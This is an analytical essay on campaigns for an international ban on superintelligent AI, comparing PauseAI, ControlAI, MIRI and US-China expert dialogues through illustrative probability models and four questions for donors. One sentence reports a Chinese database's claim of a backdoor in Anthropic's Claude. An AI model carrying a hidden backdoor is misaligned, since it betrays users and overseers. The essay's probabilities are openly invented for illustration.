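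PauseAI and ControlAI could both be right, because signing a statement is much easier than fighting for a law. The British lawmakers signed a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that the government should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. The statement did not mention a treaty or a halt. Some lawmakers have since gone further. An outside evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, says the campaign's results include two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment that would let a minister order data centers to shut down in an emergency.

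ControlAI could test whether public pressure adds anything to a briefing. Its 180,000 email subscribers have already sent lawmakers more than 200,000 messages. ControlAI could ask them to write only to a randomly chosen half of the lawmakers it has briefed, then count how many in each half give a speech or propose an amendment. If the two counts were about the same, PauseAI's explanation would look much weaker.

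The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, addresses both politicians and the public. In 2024 it announced that it wanted to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems." It was wary of ordinary lobbying because policymakers mostly seek compromises, and MIRI thinks a compromise would not prevent extinction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions an op-ed in *The Hill*, a newspaper read in Congress, that urged the US government to lead a global halt.

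MIRI's researchers have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs. Verification is central to the draft because the two governments don't trust each other.

Some people at MIRI expect that winning governments' support for a ban will mostly be a matter of getting them to understand the threat. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a page titled "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?" that begins, "Not if they understand the threat." Gao Wen has warned of catastrophic AI but opposes slowing research, so he is a counterexample unless "understand" includes believing that the danger is close.

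### Who might take over a movement

Some critics think a mass movement could do more harm than good. A commenter on PauseAI's post relayed their argument from a private group chat. In their view, campaigners gather a large "blob" of political will but are not very skilled at politics, so people who are will take it over and use it for something else. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads but which the railroads arguably used to suppress competition. AI companies might likewise set up a sham safety consortium, get it a say over which research is allowed, and block all research but their own.

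One commenter recalled that someone in a chat preferred behind-the-scenes diplomacy because "a private blob has some degree of natural protection." The best argument for this approach is that a few officials who know exactly what they want are harder to divert than a crowd. They can also make concessions to China without defending each one in public.

But another commenter pointed out that companies can capture a regulator no matter how the law that created it was passed. Quiet work also takes place where companies have the most resources. Miotti cites figures showing that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023.

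PauseAI protects itself against capture with a single clear demand and a license that lets it withdraw its name from a chapter that strays. These measures give it control over its chapters but not over what its supporters care about. A volunteer director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London march that PauseAI organized with a group called Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators who feared for their work and many people who worried about data centers and water. PauseAI says those who stayed for the closing assembly came to support a pause on their own. Even so, a government could probably satisfy much of that crowd with rules on copyright and water use.

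Another critic fears the opposite, that quiet persuasion will start an arms race. Commenting on ControlAI's plan, first published as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, this critic argued that warnings about AI had led Elon Musk to help start OpenAI. The critic expects politicians who hear the same warnings to want the technology for themselves, so a movement's "power base needs to be at the bottom." A co-author replied that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were entrepreneurs and researchers who did what such people usually do, while governments spread decisions among many cautious people.

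That reply is less reassuring about security agencies, whose job is to seek military advantage. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build one. Someone briefing officials can reduce this risk by talking less about how powerful AI may become and more about why its owners might not be able to control it.

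### What ControlAI thinks a ban would cost

Miotti and colleagues are unusual in estimating how funding would affect the odds of an international ban on superintelligence. They put the chance at about 10 percent if ControlAI has $50 million a year, and about 30 percent if it has $500 million a year.

Taken literally, the estimates imply steeply diminishing returns. If a ban had no chance without the money, the first $50 million a year would add 0.2 percentage points per million dollars, and the next $450 million would add about 0.04 per million. But a ban might happen without ControlAI, and if it had a 6 percent chance anyway, the first $50 million would add 4 points instead of 10.

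The plan's numbers come "mostly by gut feeling," according to a footnote. Readers complained that nothing in the plan explained why the higher figure was 30 percent and not 3 or 0.3. One author replied that two of the authors had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. The same author had first tried assigning a probability to each obstacle, but gave up because adding more obstacles can push the overall estimate as low as one likes.

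The footnote lists six obstacles. If the chance of overcoming each one, given that the earlier ones have been overcome, is 68 percent, the chance of overcoming all six is about 10 percent. At 50 percent each, it is less than 2 percent. The first five concern ControlAI itself, its advertising and fundraising, and public debate in a few countries. China comes up only in the sixth. Overcoming that one requires either that the US and China both join or that the other countries be strong enough to deter whoever stays out.

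ControlAI is focusing on the G7 because the group includes the most powerful countries that ControlAI is "confident can be influenced democratically." This is a sensible use of its skills, but it leaves the sixth obstacle mostly to governments that don't yet want a ban.

### A model with four steps

A simpler model helps to compare different kinds of work. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

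| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Washington is willing to accept a limit | 0.3 |
| Beijing is willing too | 0.4 |
| They agree on terms that each can verify | 0.5 |
| The agreement lasts | 0.5 |

The chance of a lasting agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.03. Doubling either Washington's probability to 0.6 or Beijing's to 0.8 raises that chance to 0.06. Every step is necessary, so a donor can't choose which one to fund on that basis.

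The choice depends on cost. Suppose $10 million of campaigning would raise the probability that Washington agrees from 0.30 to 0.33, and $1 million of expert meetings would raise Beijing's from 0.40 to 0.41. The campaign would add 0.003 to the chance of an agreement and the meetings 0.00075, so the meetings would add two and a half times as much per dollar. But if a second million only brought the same dozen professors together again, it would add almost nothing and would be better spent on the campaign.

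So it matters how neglected each kind of work is. One reader of ControlAI's plan thought at least 90 percent of its growth should be in the US, and perhaps more than all of it, which would mean shrinking its work elsewhere. ControlAI planned to spend 60 percent of its advertising money in the US. The model supports the reader's view, because no other G7 country has its own step in it. ControlAI could answer that attention is easier to get in other countries. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

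Some work affects several steps at once. A reliable way to verify limits on training would make terms easier to agree on, and it might also make each government more willing to negotiate. If it raised each of the first three probabilities by a tenth, to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.55, the chance of a lasting agreement would rise by a third, to almost 0.04.

Campaigns and persuasion can also depend on each other. A commenter on *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* preferred a plan with a 10 percent chance of getting a sitting president to accept a treaty to one with a 1 percent chance of electing a president who already wanted the treaty. Another commenter objected that the first plan would not be credible without the publicity an election campaign would bring.

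The last step, making an agreement last, gets less attention than the others. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail inside China, argues that Chinese regulators may lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. They tend to enforce AI rules in bursts that follow the Party's priorities. Enforcement of a treaty could therefore weaken when those priorities changed, even if Beijing had signed it sincerely. Doubling the chance that an agreement lasts would help as much as doubling the chance that Washington is willing to make one.

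### When American willingness changes Beijing's

In the model so far, Beijing's probability is 0.4 regardless of why Washington becomes willing. In practice, that reason could matter a great deal. Suppose a campaign doubles Washington's probability to 0.6.

| Effect on Beijing | Beijing's probability | Chance of a lasting agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More willing | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| No change | 0.4 | 0.06 |
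| Less willing | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Much less willing | 0.1 | 0.015 |

If Beijing's probability falls by half, the campaign achieves nothing, and if it falls further, the campaign does harm.

Beijing might become more willing to agree to a treaty if Americans were visibly demanding limits on their own companies, because the treaty would then look less like a trap. It might become less willing if it hoped that Western voters would restrain its rival without China conceding anything, as Soviet leaders could hope in the early 1980s. It could also become less willing if campaigners won votes in Congress by presenting a cap as a way to contain China. Chinese officials objected to Dario Amodei's essay for much the same reason.

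CISS, Tsinghua University's international security center, warns that mutual suspicion already endangers the official dialogue. Washington has expanded sanctions and export controls while asking to discuss shared risks. In China, a national database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

Beijing can also influence Washington. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, updated in October 2026, collects Chinese statements in favor of cooperation, including Xi Jinping's call that year to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." An American official who thinks China will never agree to a treaty has little reason to propose one, so the memo might make Washington more likely to do so. It would be more persuasive if it included a Chinese official offering to stop something.

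If expert meetings raised Beijing's probability from 0.4 to 0.5, and news of this raised Washington's from 0.3 to 0.36, the chance of an agreement would rise from 0.03 to 0.045. If the results of the meetings were kept entirely secret, Washington's probability would stay at 0.3 and the chance of an agreement would rise only to 0.0375.

### Four questions to ask about a plan

A donor can check a plan without inventing probabilities by asking four questions in order.

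1. **Who must agree?** The answer should name the people or bodies that could block the plan's goal. If the plan can't reach them even indirectly, low costs won't save it.
2. **What moves them?** The best evidence comes from similar officials making a similarly costly decision. A legislator's signature is poor evidence about what a defense ministry will do.
3. **Who is already working on it?** A new group may add little to a crowded field, or it may do something the existing groups avoid.
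4. **What would show failure early?** The donor and the group should agree on a sign and a date before any money changes hands, since nearly every campaign can find something encouraging to report afterward.

### The questions applied to PauseAI

PauseAI wants a binding treaty, so the US and China would both have to agree. Most of its established chapters are in Europe, and PauseAI US is a separate organization. PauseAI itself can therefore reach those two governments only through their allies. Its more realistic goal is to get a government to convene the talks, as Britain did at Bletchley Park in 2023.

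European politicians respond to PauseAI to some extent. Eight members of the European Parliament attended the Brussels conference. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led one of them, Brando Benifei, to suggest conditional restrictions on developing AI beyond certain capability thresholds. Benifei had influence over the rules because he had helped steer the EU's AI Act through parliament, but he did not have to give anything up to make the suggestion.

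PauseAI says it is the only group building a mass movement for a pause across continents. That is less true than it was, because ControlAI also wants to turn its subscribers into a grassroots movement, and about 2,000 of them have offered to take small actions every week. Still, PauseAI has spent less than $14,000 a year per country, so even a small effect could justify the cost.

One failure PauseAI watches for is "West pauses, China wins," in which people see the movement as Western and one-sided and use it to argue for racing. PauseAI's warning sign is opponents quoting the movement's materials to make that argument. That sign would not show whether Beijing was waiting for protesters to slow American companies, so PauseAI could also look for Chinese officials or state media citing Western protests as a reason to concede nothing.

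Campaigners can run an earlier test with Bricmont and the other members who said they needed public support. If thousands of constituents write to them and none of them proposes anything within a year, lack of support was not what was stopping them.

Campaigners in the United States can use Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence as a similar test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. Sanders's Senate office quoted House member Greg Casar in support. PauseAI US prioritizes sending volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. If the districts where volunteers hold these meetings produce no more cosponsors than other districts by the end of 2027, and no Republican cosponsors, the visits are probably not working.

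### The questions applied to an expert dialogue

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are better placed to reach China's leadership, which would have to agree to any lasting limit, because some of the Chinese participants advise the government. It is less clear what would persuade the leadership, since the best-documented success of Chinese AI scholars was in loosening a rule that the leadership already wanted to loosen.

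Several groups already hold such meetings, often with the same scientists, and the two governments now have their own dialogue. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of earlier official talks modest and the 2024 nuclear pledge the most significant of them. The Tsinghua center notes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new talks. The scientists could draft one, starting with a definition of an AI incident, which is still missing.

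A test of failure has to be specific enough to give a clear result. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named the upcoming World AI Conference as an early test of how seriously China's top leaders took the country's new AI safety network, CnAISDA. CnAISDA hosted a session there, but that didn't show whether the leaders cared about its work.

A donor to the International Dialogues could give them one year to attract a participant from China's planning agency or security services and to receive a written question from a ministry. If neither happens, the donor should stop paying for similar meetings, even if the next joint statement is the strongest yet.
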